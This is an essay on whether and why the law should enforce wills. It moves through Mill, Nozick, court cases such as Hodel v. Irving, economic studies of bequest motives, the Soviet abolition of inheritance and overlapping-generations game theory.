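Most legal systems treat wills and inheritance by relatives as parts of one scheme, but John Stuart Mill separated them in *The Principles of Political Economy* (1848). He held that the power of bequest belongs to the idea of private property, because nobody fully owns a thing unless she can give it away "at death or during life". He excluded inheritance without a will from that idea, where the owner has made no choice for the law to respect.

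Mill thought parents owed their children an education and a fair chance of earning a successful living, but not wealth. He tested this by asking what a decent father owed an illegitimate child, because people judged that child's claims without being distracted by family position. He concluded that a father generally owed his other children no more than this, though he owed rather more to those he had raised in luxury. Brothers, cousins and nephews, in Mill's view, had no claim as relatives. If an owner died without a will, he thought the state should pay the children what their parent owed them and could keep the rest.

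Margaret's estate shows how far Mill's position is from existing law. With a valid will, she could leave Tom his £130,000. If she died without one, Mill would ask whether she had already given her sons a fair start. If she had, the state could take the whole £270,000, which English law would give to Tom and Colin.

Mill nevertheless allowed the law to limit bequests, because he saw property as a means to an end. He opposed instructions that bound one heir after another forever. He also rejected forced heirship, as practised in France, because a child might have behaved badly or might already have enough. He proposed capping what any one person could receive by bequest or inheritance at a sum large enough for a comfortable independence. A rich testator could still give away everything, but she would have to divide it among more people.

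His argument depends on treating gifts at death like gifts during life, and he never explains how someone can give a thing away once she is dead. This gap matters less for him than it would for a believer in natural rights. If property exists because it serves human purposes, the law can add a power of bequest when that also serves them, for instance by encouraging people to save.

### Nozick's change of mind

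Robert Nozick seemed unlikely to support limits on inheritance. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he argued that people are entitled to whatever they acquired fairly or received from someone who was entitled to it. His famous example begins with any distribution of money that seems fair. A million fans then each pay a little extra to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain. Chamberlain ends up rich, but Nozick saw no injustice to correct because everyone chose to pay him. Under this theory, a bequest looks like another voluntary transfer.

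Bird-Pollan (2012), in *Nozick, Libertarianism, and the Estate Tax*, argues that Nozick's own premises do not support a right to bequeath property. Nozick drew on Locke's idea that people come to own things by mixing their labour with them. The moral claim therefore belongs to the person who did the work, not to her children, and ends when she dies. The children of the fans who paid to watch Wilt Chamberlain did not agree to his fortune either, so Bird-Pollan thinks each generation has to judge afresh whether its starting point is just.

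The objection that the fans' children never consented is less convincing than the objection that Chamberlain's own entitlement ends at death. Nozick required consent only from the people making a transfer. If Chamberlain gives his son a house while he is alive, the fans' children have no veto, and it is hard to see why his death should give them one. But if his entitlement ends when he dies, nobody has the authority to make the transfer.

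Nozick later moved away from unlimited inheritance, though for different reasons. In *The Examined Life*, Nozick (1989) asked whether wealth should pass down through many generations. Bruenig (2013), in *The late Nozick warmed up to coercive violence*, sets out Nozick's answer. Nozick thought that a bequest expresses love, and that wealth the giver created carries something of her identity. Neither is true when an heir passes the same money to people the original owner never knew. He also thought the resulting inequalities seemed unfair. He therefore proposed that the state subtract from each estate whatever its owner had inherited.

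Suppose Tom inherits £130,000 from Margaret and dies with £200,000. Ignoring inflation, he could leave £70,000, the amount he had added. If he died with £100,000, he could leave nothing. Margaret could still choose Tom as her heir, but her money could pass by inheritance only once.

This is a large retreat from the earlier book, in which an heir who fairly received money owned it as completely as someone who had earned it. Under the later proposal, whether Tom may leave his money to his children depends on how he got it.

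### Whether a ban on wills could work

People who find this too abstract often reply that a ban on wills would achieve little. Margaret could give Tom the house now and reserve a right to live there until she died. She could make him a joint owner, so that the whole house became his if he outlived her. She could put her savings in a trust she could cancel. Kinsella adds that she could hand her property to a company that promised to distribute it later, and hire a second company to police the first.

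American officials have given people such advice. In January 1983 Congress barred owners of some very small shares in Native American reservation land from leaving those shares to anyone. Seven weeks later, the Bureau of Indian Affairs sent its offices a memorandum on how owners could avoid the ban. An owner could buy more shares to exceed the size limit, divide the land so that her part became larger, or give her share to a relative and keep the use of it for life. Justice Stevens quoted the memorandum in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Hodel v. Irving* (1987).

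The reply does show that banning wills alone would be clumsy. Well-advised owners would avoid the ban, while people who died suddenly or could not afford a lawyer would lose the power to choose their heirs. To close the loopholes, a government would have to stop living people from making certain gifts, a much more serious interference with ownership.

But people can get around many rules that violate nobody's rights, and the substitutes for a will differ from it in important ways. If Margaret gives Tom the house and keeps a life interest, she cannot change her mind when he stops visiting. Tom also has his own right to the house from that day, so a court can later protect him without enforcing a dead woman's wishes. A trust that she can cancel gives her nearly everything a will would, so it raises the same problem. The trustee has to keep following her instructions after she dies. Ownership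 may well entitle Margaret to make the irrevocable gift, but that right does not include a right to use a will or a revocable trust.

### Bequests as gifts between people

In *Freedom of Testamentary Disposition*, Miller (2023) finds the usual defences of broad testamentary freedom inadequate, whether they appeal to property, personal autonomy, benefits to society or a duty to provide for others. He bases the freedom instead on the morality of giving, arguing that wills let people act on good motives, practise virtues such as generosity, and take part in relationships that belong to a good human life.

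Miller's central case is a gift at death that the giver sincerely means as a gift, according to *Philosophical Foundations of the Law of Express Trusts* (2024), Bar News' review of the book containing his chapter. Other wills are better or worse examples of it. Margaret's bequests to Rosie and the hospice fit the central case well. If she left Colin out purely to hurt him, her will would still be valid, but Miller could call it morally defective. It is harder to explain what is wrong with spite under a theory based on the owner's right to do as she likes.

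An obvious objection is that generosity usually requires a sacrifice, and Margaret gives up her money only when she can no longer spend it. Someone who hoards a fortune all her life and then leaves it to a hospital is not an especially good example of generosity. But Margaret could not know how long she would live or what care she would need. For a person of modest means, a will may be the only safe way to make a large gift. Margaret may also have gone without things to have something to leave. Miller's account is most plausible for people like her, and less so for a billionaire who could have given away most of his money decades earlier without changing how he lived.

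Miller's argument justifies less than American law allows. People could still be generous under Mill's cap or Nozick's subtraction, and the law could set aside something for a dependent child without preventing other gifts. A trust for descendants who will be born a century from now is hard to describe as part of a relationship with them. Bar News reports that Miller treats his account as a starting point for debates about inheritance tax and the scope of testamentary freedom. He gives lawmakers a good reason to allow wills, but it is harder to derive from his argument a right that restricting wills would violate.

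### How courts have divided

American judges long agreed with Blackstone. One example is the U.S. Supreme Court case *Irving Trust Co. v. Day* (1942), which concerned a widow's claim to her husband's estate. In 1922, two days before marrying John McGlone, Helena Day Snyder signed a statement on hotel notepaper giving up any claim to his estate. New York later gave surviving spouses a right to a share of the estate regardless of the will, and required a more formal document to waive it. McGlone's will left her $2,000. In 1934 he amended it, which brought it under the new law, and after his death she claimed the larger share the law allowed.

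His executors argued that New York had unconstitutionally destroyed the earlier agreement. The Court disagreed, and said that "the dead hand rules succession only by sufferance". It added that nothing in the federal constitution would stop a state from abolishing wills altogether. The Court did not need to go that far, since New York had only protected a widow.

Congress came much closer with its 1983 law on reservation land. The government had divided reservations into individual plots in the late nineteenth century, and each death split their ownership further. One 40-acre plot worth $8,000 had 439 owners. The owner of the smallest share was due one cent every 177 years, and officials estimated that managing the plot cost $17,560 a year. Under the law, a share passed to the tribe without compensation when its owner died if the share made up 2% or less of a plot and had earned less than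 $100 in the previous year.

Four members of the Oglala Sioux Tribe who together owned 41 such shares died between March and June 1983. One estate lost shares worth about $100, and another lost about $2,700. The heirs sued, and in *Hodel v. Irving* the Court held that Congress had taken property without paying for it, which the Fifth Amendment forbids.

The heirs had no rights of their own in the land before the owners died. They won by asserting the dead owners' right to pass it on. The Secretary of the Interior would normally have represented the dead owners, but he was also in charge of enforcing the law, so the Court let the heirs do it. It reasoned that the heirs would argue the case vigorously because they stood to receive the land.

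The Court accepted that Congress had a serious problem to solve. It said it might have upheld the law if the law had not abolished both wills and inheritance for these shares, even when leaving a share to another part-owner would have reduced the number of owners. The Court called the power to pass property to one's family a valuable right that had existed in some form since feudal times. Owners could easily avoid the ban through trusts and other lifetime arrangements, but the Court did not think these were an adequate substitute for passing on property at death.

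Congress amended the law to let owners leave these small shares to people who already held part of the same plot. In 1996, the government's lawyer argued before the U.S. Supreme Court that the Court had struck down the original version because it completely removed owners' power to pass on the land. The Court struck down the amended law as well, in *Babbitt v. Youpee* (1997), because few owners could have left these shares to their own children.

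These cases conflict less than they seem to. In *Hodel* the Court listed *Irving Trust* among the precedents it was reaffirming, and said that legislators still had broad authority to change the rules of succession. It suggested that Congress could abolish inheritance without a will for these shares, so that owners would have to name an heir. The Court also did not need to find a natural right of bequest. Blackstone could agree that the law created the power to leave land, and that the government had to pay before taking that power away from people who already owned land with it. But a state that could afford the compensation might still abolish the power. *Hodel* also leaves some doubt about whether the sweeping statement in *Irving Trust* would still hold if a state actually tried to abolish the power for all property.

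Article 14 of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, guarantees property and the right of inheritance together, and leaves their content and limits to legislation. German legislators can therefore tax estates and regulate wills, but they cannot abolish private inheritance by an ordinary statute. In 2005 the Federal Constitutional Court held that the guarantee also protects a minimum share for the owner's children, whether or not they need the money. Under German law Colin could claim half of what he would have received without a will, which on Margaret's figures is £67,500. The constitution protects that claim as well as Margaret's freedom to make a will, so the German parliament could not simply abolish the claim.

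## What living owners gain when wills are enforced

Suppose Margaret signed her will three years before she died. For those three years she could expect Rosie to get £130,000 and Colin to get nothing, which presumably pleased her. It also gave her a reason to keep her savings. If she had believed that a court would refuse to enforce the will, she might have spent the money on cruises, or given it to Rosie early and left herself short.

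Margaret benefited while she was alive, so these three years are enough to support an argument for enforcing wills. The argument does not depend on whether Joan could harm a dead woman, or on whether ownership naturally includes a power of bequest. Economists call this judging a rule ex ante, by its effects on people before the owner dies. Judging a rule ex post means considering its effects on the people left afterwards.

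Kelly (2013), in *Restricting Testamentary Freedom*, criticizes courts for increasingly overriding a giver's wishes to help the particular heirs in front of them. If owners come to expect this, Kelly argues, they may be less happy, build up less property and change the gifts they make while alive. Future heirs could then end up with less.

### Why owners wait until they die

A grandmother could give her granddaughter money now, when it might do more good than a bequest later. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of Property Law*, explains that many people wait because they learn more each year about who needs help and who would use it well. They may also want to keep money for a cause that does not exist yet, just as AIDS research did not exist in 1970.

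Margaret could have insured against outliving her savings by buying an annuity, a contract that pays an income until death in return for a lump sum. But an annuity leaves nothing for the heirs, and she could not have withdrawn the money faster if she had needed full-time nursing. With a will, she could keep her savings for emergencies and still decide who got whatever was left.

Waiting also lets an owner act on facts that a court could not establish. Shavell points out that a clause cutting a son's share if he neglected his mother would be hard to apply, because a judge cannot easily find out how attentive he was. Margaret could see for herself whether Tom visited, and rewrite her will if he stopped.

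Shavell argues that leaving property to someone is one way of using it, so a state that prevents this makes property less valuable to its owner and gives her less reason to work for it. He allows for exceptions. If a man leaves his wife penniless because he knows the state will support her, taxpayers partly fund his gift to somebody else.

### The price of a memorial to a cat

Shavell extends this argument to dead-hand control, where it seems weakest. He imagines an owner who wants her land set aside for ever as a memorial to her cat. One objection is that she will not be alive to enjoy it, while living people could use the land. He replies that she enjoys the prospect now and pays for it by refusing to sell. The price of land reflects everything that future users would give for it, so she gives up that whole sum. In his view she has weighed her wish against theirs, much as a driver does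 when she buys petrol that others could have used.

He uses the same reasoning against people who would let the memorial stand for a few years and then end it. A longer memorial already costs the owner more. Suppose the land is worth £100,000 and the interest rate is 5%. A buyer who had to wait a year for it would pay about £95,200 today, so a one-year memorial costs the owner £4,800. A buyer who had to wait ten years would pay about £61,400, so a ten-year memorial costs the owner £38,600.

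But the same arithmetic undermines Shavell's reply when the period is very long. A buyer who had to wait a century would pay only about £760. An owner who has already decided on a hundred-year memorial can therefore make it perpetual for another £760, although this denies the land to everyone born afterwards. The price reflects what those people's use is worth to today's buyers, who care little about it.

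Shavell accepts a version of this worry. If future people count as much as present ones, the present generation may control more than it should, since it owns everything only because it came first. He gives two other reasons for limiting the dead hand, and Kelly accepts similar ones. First, owners cannot foresee everything. A collector who insists that his paintings stay in a certain museum might have chosen another if he had known that the first would lose most of its visitors, and after his death nobody can ask him. Second, conditions can harm outsiders, as when a donor leaves land for a park that only one race may use. All three reasons are compatible with ex ante reasoning, because none depends on the present heirs' preference for having the property free of conditions.

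### When helping today's heirs hurts later ones

Gerry Beyer reviewed Kelly's article in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, and compared the English and American rules on changing a trust. The English rule, under which Rosie could demand her money at 18, may be better for beneficiaries once the owner is dead. The stricter American rule might still be better when judged before a trust exists, because it reassures people who are deciding whether to create one.

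For example, suppose a hundred grandparents have died, each leaving £130,000 in trust until a grandchild turns 25. The grandchildren are now 20. Getting the money immediately would be worth an extra £10,000 to each of them, because they could pay for training without expensive loans. If a court ignores the age condition and releases the money, the grandchildren gain £1 million in total and no living person loses anything.

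The next hundred grandparents hear about the ruling from their solicitors. Most leave their wills as they are. Fifteen lose confidence in the arrangement and spend £40,000 more on themselves. Five leave everything to a donkey sanctuary because they don't want a 20-year-old to have it. The table compares what their grandchildren get with what they would have got if courts had enforced the condition, including the £10,000 benefit of early payment for each grandchild who still inherits.

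| Response of later grandparents | Number | Effect on each grandchild | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 80 | +£10,000 | +£800,000 |
| Save £40,000 less | 15 | −£30,000 | −£450,000 |
| Leave the money elsewhere | 5 | −£130,000 | −£650,000 |
| All | 100 | | −£300,000 |

This second group of grandchildren loses £300,000. If later grandparents respond the same way, four such groups lose £1.2 million in total, more than the first group gained.

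The result depends on how many owners respond. Let g be the value of early payment, s the share of owners who save less and c the amount by which they cut their saving. Let d be the share who leave the money elsewhere and B the full bequest. Ignoring the condition makes later heirs better off on average if:

(1 − d) × g > (s × c) + (d × B)

With the figures in the table, the left side is £9,500 and the right side is £12,500. If only two grandparents in a hundred saved less and one chose the donkeys, the right side would fall to £2,100. Later grandchildren would then gain £780,000 in every group, and the court would do well to keep ignoring the condition.

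These sums count only the grandchildren. Others benefit from the money the grandchildren lose, since some grandparents had better holidays and the sanctuary got £650,000. But those grandparents would have preferred the original arrangement if they could have relied on it, so they lose something too.

Owners have little reason to respond when a court makes a change that they would have wanted. If Rosie needed an operation at 20, releasing the money early would probably encourage other grandparents to set up trusts, because few of them would want a trustee to refuse. Beyer cites the Uniform Trust Code, an American model law under which courts may change a trust for unanticipated circumstances but must follow the giver's probable intention. Owners are more likely to respond when judges override what they care about, but only if they hear about it and have something else they would like to do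 with the money. Few people follow trust law, so a single ruling might have little effect until solicitors began to warn their clients.

Kelly's other concern is hindsight. A judge who meets Rosie at 20 may find a sensible young woman with a place at college and conclude that the delay is pointless. But Margaret had to decide when Rosie was three, and she was guarding against the chance that Rosie would be reckless at 20. The precaution was not foolish merely because Rosie turned out well.

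### Whether people save in order to leave something

Enforcing wills encourages saving only if people save partly for their heirs, and they may not. A retired man who cares only about himself will still keep some money in case he lives to 100, and if he dies at 75, his children will get it. Economists call this an accidental bequest. If every bequest were accidental, courts could ignore wills without reducing anyone's saving.

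Hurd (1987), in *Savings of the Elderly and Desired Bequests*, tested for a deliberate bequest motive by following the same older Americans for ten years. Earlier studies had compared people of different ages at one moment and often found that the older ones were richer, as if they were still saving for their heirs. Hurd found that his subjects were spending down their wealth. He assumed that people with children wanted to leave bequests and people without children did not, so parents should have spent their wealth more slowly. They spent it faster, even after he allowed for differences in initial income and wealth. In a later study he found a bequest motive, but it was too small to matter much.

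The weak point is the assumption about children. A childless woman may want to leave money to a niece or a hospice, and a father may think he has done enough for his sons. Kopczuk and Lupton (2005), in *To Leave or Not To Leave*, therefore inferred the motive from spending data. They used surveys from 1995 to 2000 of retired single Americans born in 1923 or earlier. In their statistical model, they assumed that some people wanted to leave money and others did not, without specifying who was which. They then estimated the mix that best explained how much people of a given age, income and wealth spent.

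About three-quarters of these people appeared to have a bequest motive, and those who had it spent about 25% less on average. The probability of having the motive was 79% for people with children and 63% for people without. When Kopczuk and Lupton reran their model using Hurd's assumption, the difference in spending shrank to 0.2%. Hurd therefore seems to have found a small effect largely because he put people in the wrong groups.

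They estimated that people in their sample would leave 78% of their wealth behind when they died, and that the bequest motive accounted for 53% of that. These people would therefore leave about two-fifths of their wealth because they wanted to, and nearly as much by accident. The motive had almost no effect on the spending of people with less than $25,000 and the largest effect on that of the wealthy.

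Kopczuk and Lupton concede that their method cannot fully separate a wish to leave money from other reasons for keeping it, such as status or fear of medical bills. They found that people who expected high medical costs were no more likely to spend as if they had a bequest motive, and that people with private health insurance were no less likely to do so. This makes fear of medical bills a less convincing explanation, but it doesn't rule out status.

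Lockwood (2018), in *Incidental Bequests and the Choice to Self-Insure Late-Life Risks*, found a cleverer way to separate fear from generosity as motives for saving. A year in an American nursing home cost about $84,000 in 2010, and more than half of 50-year-olds will live in one at some point. Yet only about 10% of people over 65 have long-term care insurance, and only about 5% of retirees buy annuities. If retirees spend their wealth slowly because they fear these costs, it is strange that so few of them insure, and without that fear their slow spending is hard to explain.

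Lockwood fitted several models to the saving and insurance choices of single American retirees. A model with a bequest motive could explain both why middle-class retirees spent their savings slowly and why they lacked insurance, while models in which people cared only about their own consumption could explain either fact but not both. Someone who would like her children to have the money loses less by keeping a large reserve, because whatever she doesn't need goes to them. She therefore has less reason to buy insurance, particularly as a typical American policy returned only 82 cents in benefits for each dollar of premiums.

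Insurers also turn many people away, and Medicaid, the public programme for people with little money, pays for many nursing-home stays. These facts help explain why so few people insure, but they explain less about the choices of wealthy retirees, who could afford the premiums and would not qualify for Medicaid until they had spent most of their money. Lockwood cites three other recent studies that used different evidence, such as survey questions about people's plans and records of who receives Medicaid, and all three also concluded that bequest motives matter.

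This result suggests that if courts stopped honouring wills, owners might keep saving at 40 but buy annuities at 70 and use up what they had saved, leaving their heirs with little.

### Bequests as payment for attention

Owners may have a less generous reason for wanting reliable wills. Bernheim, Shleifer and Summers (1984), in *Bequests as a Means of Payment*, an early version of a well-known 1985 article, studied parents who use an inheritance to get attention from their children. In their model, a parent sets a standard of good behaviour. Any child who falls short gets nothing, and the others divide that child's share. If all of them fall short, the one who came closest gets everything, so the parent never has to make the unbelievable threat of disinheriting the whole family. The threat doesn't work on an only child, who has no rival.

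They tested this on American survey data from 1969 to 1975, covering 855 married couples with at least two children and 311 with one. They scored contact by how many children visited or telephoned, counting a child who did so weekly four times as much as one who did so monthly. In the larger families, parents heard from their children more if they had more wealth to leave, but not if they had larger pensions, which stop at death. Parents in poor health generally heard from their children less, but poor health increased contact when there was a lot to inherit. In one-child families, the link between contact and inheritable wealth disappeared or reversed.

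The contrast between savings and pensions is striking because both could pay for train tickets and telephone calls, but only savings can be left to the children. The finding is still fragile, since a simple comparison showed no clear link between contact and inheritable wealth. The link appeared only when the economists used the parents' lifetime earnings to predict that wealth, which assumes that earnings did not affect contact in any other way. That assumption is debatable, because a parent who worked long hours may have had a different relationship with her children from the start. Kopczuk and Lupton also looked for signs of such bargaining and found that parents with more children living within ten miles were slightly more likely to have a bequest motive, but the difference was not statistically significant.

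Shavell doubts that the motive can explain bequests on its own, since a parent can reward attention with large Christmas presents. He thinks people keep wealth until death mainly for other reasons and get some influence over their children as a by-product. Any bargaining that does take place depends on the courts, because Tom has no reason to visit for the sake of an inheritance if a judge will divide the estate equally whatever the will says. But some of this benefit to owners is a loss to their heirs. In the model of Bernheim and his colleagues, the parent takes the entire gain from the exchange, and the children end up no better off than if they had stayed away and received nothing.

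### From wanting heirs to needing wills

These studies give good evidence that many people, especially richer ones, save partly to leave an inheritance. They do not show how much less people would save if courts ignored their wills, because none compares owners who could rely on the courts with owners who could not.

The answer depends on what would happen to the property instead. If courts ignored every will but gave estates to the closest relatives, a widow who wanted her sons to have everything would have no reason to change her plans. Margaret, who wanted to pass over Colin, might change hers. If the state took everything, both women would lose their reason to save for their heirs. The evidence on bequest motives is therefore a stronger reason to let property pass to people the owner cares about than to enforce every condition she attaches.

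People do not always save less when their property is less secure, either. Shavell gives an example in which workers who lose half of what they produce work longer hours because they need a minimum to live on, though they are still worse off. Similarly, a grandmother determined that Rosie should receive £130,000 might save more if she expected only half of what she left to reach Rosie. Studies of how people respond to estate taxes provide more direct evidence, though a tax takes only part of an estate and the owner still decides who gets the rest.

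### The Soviet abolition of inheritance

In April 1918 the Bolshevik government went much further than taxing inheritance. It abolished inheritance, whether by will or by law, and declared that a dead person's property would go to the state. Under a large exception, the surviving spouse and close relatives could take over estates worth up to 10,000 roubles, particularly those consisting of a homestead, furniture and the tools of a working household. Relatives who were unable to work and had too little to live on could also claim support from larger estates until the state set up general social insurance. A decree the following month banned gifts of more than 10,000 roubles, which removed the most obvious way to avoid the first decree.

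Inheritance partly returned four years later, under the New Economic Policy, which again permitted private trade and small private businesses. A law of May 1922 and the Civil Code adopted that autumn allowed people to inherit up to 10,000 gold roubles, then worth about $5,000. Under the code, only the spouse, direct descendants and dependants who could not work could inherit. A testator could choose among them but could not leave her money to a friend.

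The Soviet government wanted private owners to invest and produce. The code granted citizens civil rights for the stated purpose of developing the country's productive forces. Soviet lawyers also defended inheritance as a way to support widows and orphans while the state could not afford to. In 1926 the government removed the cap on inheritance, partly so that private businesses could outlast their owners.

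This sequence fits Kelly and Shavell's argument, but it is weak evidence about inheritance alone because much else changed in the same years. The government had abolished private ownership of land in 1917 and seized the banks. It took over large-scale industry and much city housing in the summer of 1918. Civil war followed, officials requisitioned grain from peasants, and inflation destroyed the value of money. By 1921 industrial output was about a third of its 1913 level. A farmer who expected officials to take his surplus in the autumn had little reason to grow one, whatever the inheritance law.

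The recovery is just as hard to interpret, because inheritance returned along with private trade and a fixed tax that replaced requisitioning. Many poor households had also never lost the power to pass on their belongings, because small estates were exempt. The episode is better evidence of what officials believed, since a government with strong ideological objections to inheritance decided it needed to restore some of it once it wanted private people to invest.

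### Why anyone would pay for the rule today

Even if reliable wills made every owner happier and every group of heirs richer, a ruling on Margaret's estate could not change how much she saved, because she is already dead. If a court could give her £270,000 to someone else and convince everyone that it would never do so again, later owners would have no reason to change their behaviour.

Economists call this problem time inconsistency. Before Margaret dies, it is worth promising to carry out her will, because the promise affects what she does. After she dies, it can no longer affect her, and the people who made it may prefer to break it. Shavell contrasts his cat lover with the driver in this respect. Nobody can recover the petrol the driver has burned, but a later generation can always take back the cat lover's land. He predicts that states will restrict dead-hand control whether or not this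 is good policy, because the living have both the power to use the property and an interest in doing so. He thinks this is especially likely when the dead are at least a generation away and few people feel any bond with them.

Each living owner has a stake in the general practice of enforcing wills. But the judge who hears Colin's case may have a will of her own and still doubt that her ruling will affect how another judge treats that will thirty years later. A young voter with no savings and no rich relatives might gain from a single seizure of everything left by people who died last year. Owners as a group would lose if the seizure made them expect another, but each would bear only a small part of that loss, and the oldest might die before it affected them. In the example of the hundred trusts, the grandchildren who gain £1 million are in court asking for it, and the people who would lose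 may not have been born yet.

The ex ante argument therefore gives owners a reason to want the rule, but it doesn't give the people who decide today's case a sufficient reason to follow it. They would have one if breaking Margaret's will made others more likely to break their own wills after they die, which models of repeated dealings between generations are meant to show.

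## Enforcement as a bargain between generations

If people honour only the wills of those who honoured other people's wills, anyone who hopes to leave property has a selfish reason to let Margaret's will stand. Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what other people choose, have analysed bargains like this for decades. Most of that work is about pensions, which differ from wills in some ways that complicate the comparison.

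### The simplest version of the bargain

Suppose the people who hold power in 2030 decide what happens to the property of everyone who has just died. They can carry out the wills, or void them and keep the property. By 2060 these people have begun to die, and a new group makes the same decision about their wills. This repeats in 2090 and so on without end.

Voiding the wills is worth 10 to the people of 2030. Confidence in old age that their own wills will stand is worth 15 to them, but it comes later, so they give it less weight. If this weight, called the discount factor, is 0.8, the confidence is worth 0.8 × 15 = 12 to them in 2030.

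Everyone expects the people of 2060 to honour these wills only if the people of 2030 honoured the wills before them. Honouring is then worth 12 and seizing is worth 10, so the people of 2030 honour. With a discount factor of 0.6, honouring is worth only 9, and they seize. If S is the value of seizing, C the value of confidence and δ the discount factor, honouring pays when:

δ × C ≥ S

With these numbers, the discount factor has to be at least two-thirds. The table shows what the people of 2030 get in each case when the factor is 0.8.

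| What they do | They expect their own wills to stand | They expect their own wills to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Honour the earlier wills | 12 | 0 |
| Seize the property | 22 | 10 |

Seizing leaves them 10 better off in either column. Their only reason to honour is that their choice affects which column they end up in.

Over thirty years, the bargain works only for people who discount the future at less than about 1.4% a year, the rate that gives a discount factor of two-thirds. Someone who discounts at 5% a year has a factor of about 0.23, so the later confidence is worth only 3.5 to her. The bargain works much better for people close to old age. If the confidence comes after five years, it is worth about 11.8 at the same 5% rate, and honouring is the better choice. Other things being equal, a judge of 65 therefore has a better reason to keep the bargain than a voter of 30.

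### A penalty that comes after death

The people who seized property in 2030 are dead by the time anyone voids their wills, so unlike offenders in most games of this kind, they don't live to suffer the penalty. Shubik (1980) notes in *Intergenerational Political Economy* that a player cannot influence the dead.

The penalty therefore deters people only through what they expect while they are alive. It does not restrain the people of 2030 if they wrongly expect their successors to be lenient, but they will behave well if they expect punishment, even if nobody would have punished them. By the time the people of 2060 decide, the fear of punishment has already worked or failed, so they need a reason of their own to carry out the threat.

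People who punish a breach of the bargain have a reason to do so, because they keep the property they seize. Punishing someone usually hurts the punisher too, as when a shop cuts its own prices to hurt a rival, and much of the theory of repeated games is about how to make people willing to punish anyway. With wills, everyone would like to be entitled to punish, so the bargain needs a rule that separates justified seizure from theft.

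*Cooperation in An Overlapping Generations Experiment* (Offerman, Potters and Verbon, 1998) discusses three rules for playing a game with this structure. The harshest is the grim trigger, under which each generation honours wills only if every earlier generation did. The threat is credible because, after one seizure, everybody expects their own will to be ignored whatever they do, so they might as well take the 10. But a single seizure then ends inheritance for ever. Real societies seem to be more forgiving, since even the Soviet government soon restored much of the right to inherit that it had abolished.

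Tit-for-tat is milder, since each generation copies the one before, but its threat is empty. If the people of 2030 seize, the people of 2060 are supposed to void their wills. But if they do, the people of 2090 will copy them, and the people of 2060 will end up with 10. If they let the 2030 wills stand instead, their own wills will stand too, and they get 12. So they won't punish the people of 2030, who can foresee this.

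The third rule, which Offerman and his colleagues call "defector-detector", treats a generation that only punished thieves as if it had honoured every will. People count the consecutive seizures just before them. One seizure means a theft, which they should punish, while two mean a theft followed by a punishment, so they should honour the wills. With a discount factor of 0.8, everyone has a reason to follow this rule. Honouring the wills of an honest generation brings 12 instead of 10, and voiding the wills of thieves brings 22 instead of 12, because the punishers take the property and keep their good standing.

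The 22 also gives a generation a reason to call the previous owners thieves. If it can persuade its successors, it gets the property without endangering its own wills. Revolutionaries often say this about the people they expropriate, and sometimes they are right. The rule can work only if there is a record of who seized what and why, and the people who profit from the accusation do not control it.

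Voiding a thief's will takes money from his heirs, who may be children, and a kind generation might be unwilling to do that. In *The Socially Optimal Level of Altruism*, Povey (2012) studied a model in which people take turns having the chance to harm someone else for gain, and can direct later harms at those who misbehaved. More altruism reduces the temptation to harm others, but it also makes people less willing to punish. Povey found that cooperation breaks down when people care about others almost as much as themselves. In the case of wills, people who would never rob Rosie might also refuse to disinherit a robber's granddaughter, and the robber could rely on that.

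### From pensions to a general theorem

The theory began with Samuelson (1958), *An exact consumption-loan model of interest*, which introduced the overlapping-generations model, in which each person's limited lifetime overlaps with those of older and younger people. Workers in the model want to provide for their old age, but the goods they produce cannot be stored. They would all be better off if each generation of workers supported the retired and received support in turn. But the retired have nothing to offer workers in return, and the people who would later support those workers are not yet around to promise anything. Samuelson suggested that money could solve the problem, since workers can sell goods for tokens and spend them when they are old.

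In 1975 the economist Peter Hammond modelled this as a game in which each player in a line decides once whether to support the player before. He showed that selfish players could keep a pension scheme going by supporting only those who had kept it going themselves. According to Offerman and colleagues, Hammond thought it reasonable to expect players to see the benefit of this outcome and settle on it.

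Shubik worked through a version with three ages. Only the middle-aged receive food, and each divides 3 units among her child, herself and her parent. A person's welfare is the sum of the square roots of what she eats at each age, so she does better if she eats evenly over her life. If every middle-aged person gives one unit to her child, keeps one and gives one to her parent, everybody's lifetime welfare is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. If they all ignore the past and think only of themselves, each keeps all 3 units and her lifetime welfare is √3, or about 1.73.

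Shubik then supposed that each middle-aged person supports her child and parent only if she saw her parents do the same. Someone who was fed as a child but then keeps everything gets 1 + 1.73 + 0 = 2.73, because her own child will let her starve in old age. That is less than the 3 she gets by supporting them, so even selfish people continue the support.

Shubik obtained the same division of food in several other ways, including love between the generations, a tax that people vote for, and lending backed by penalties for default. He concluded that only evidence about real societies could show which explanation was right. Similarly, a country that reliably honours wills might be keeping a bargain or acting for some other reason. Shubik included inheritance in a version of his model with land, but he assumed the law that passed land to the next generation. His selfish old people leave their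 land behind only because they cannot eat it or take it with them, which does not explain why it should go to the person they name.

Later work was more general. *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations* (Cremer, 1986) showed that people with finite lives cooperate more in an organisation with no end date than a one-off analysis would predict. It can even be best to give the hardest jobs to the youngest workers, because they have a whole career of benefits to lose. *A repeated game with finitely lived overlapping generations of players* (Salant, 1991) gave one of the first proofs of what game theorists call a folk theorem for such settings.

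Under a folk theorem, a very wide range of outcomes can be an equilibrium, a pattern in which nobody can gain by changing only their own behavior. In the version Kandori (1992) proves in *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players*, players can come as close as they like to any mutually beneficial outcome if they live long enough and their lives overlap for long enough.

Both conditions matter because a player about to die has no future cooperation to lose and might cheat freely. A young person who cheats gives up decades of cooperation for one gain, and the longer she expects to live, the more she loses. Morooka (2022), in *A New Folk Theorem in OLG Games*, discourages late cheating by giving each player an especially good stretch just before retirement, which the others withdraw if he misbehaves late in life. A reliable will is a little like that final bonus, because other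 people can still take it away from a person of 90, although she has to enjoy it in advance.

The long overlap between generations may also make the real bargain stronger than the one in the simple game. Somebody who helps to void wills at 40 may live for another forty years among younger people, who can punish her while she is alive by refusing to fund her pension or keep their contracts with her.

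### What a folk theorem leaves open

A folk theorem shows that honouring wills could be stable among selfish people, but not that it will happen, because seizing estates is stable too. If everyone expects their successors to seize regardless of what they themselves do, honouring a will brings 0 and seizing brings 10, so everyone seizes and the expectation proves correct.

The theorem does not determine which wills people honour, either. A bargain could protect every will, as in much of the United States, or only the part of an estate that German law lets a parent give away freely. It could protect a custom of burying gold with its owner, if enough people wanted the same for themselves. So even if a bargain explains why the living defer to the dead, something else has to explain how much control over property they let the dead have.

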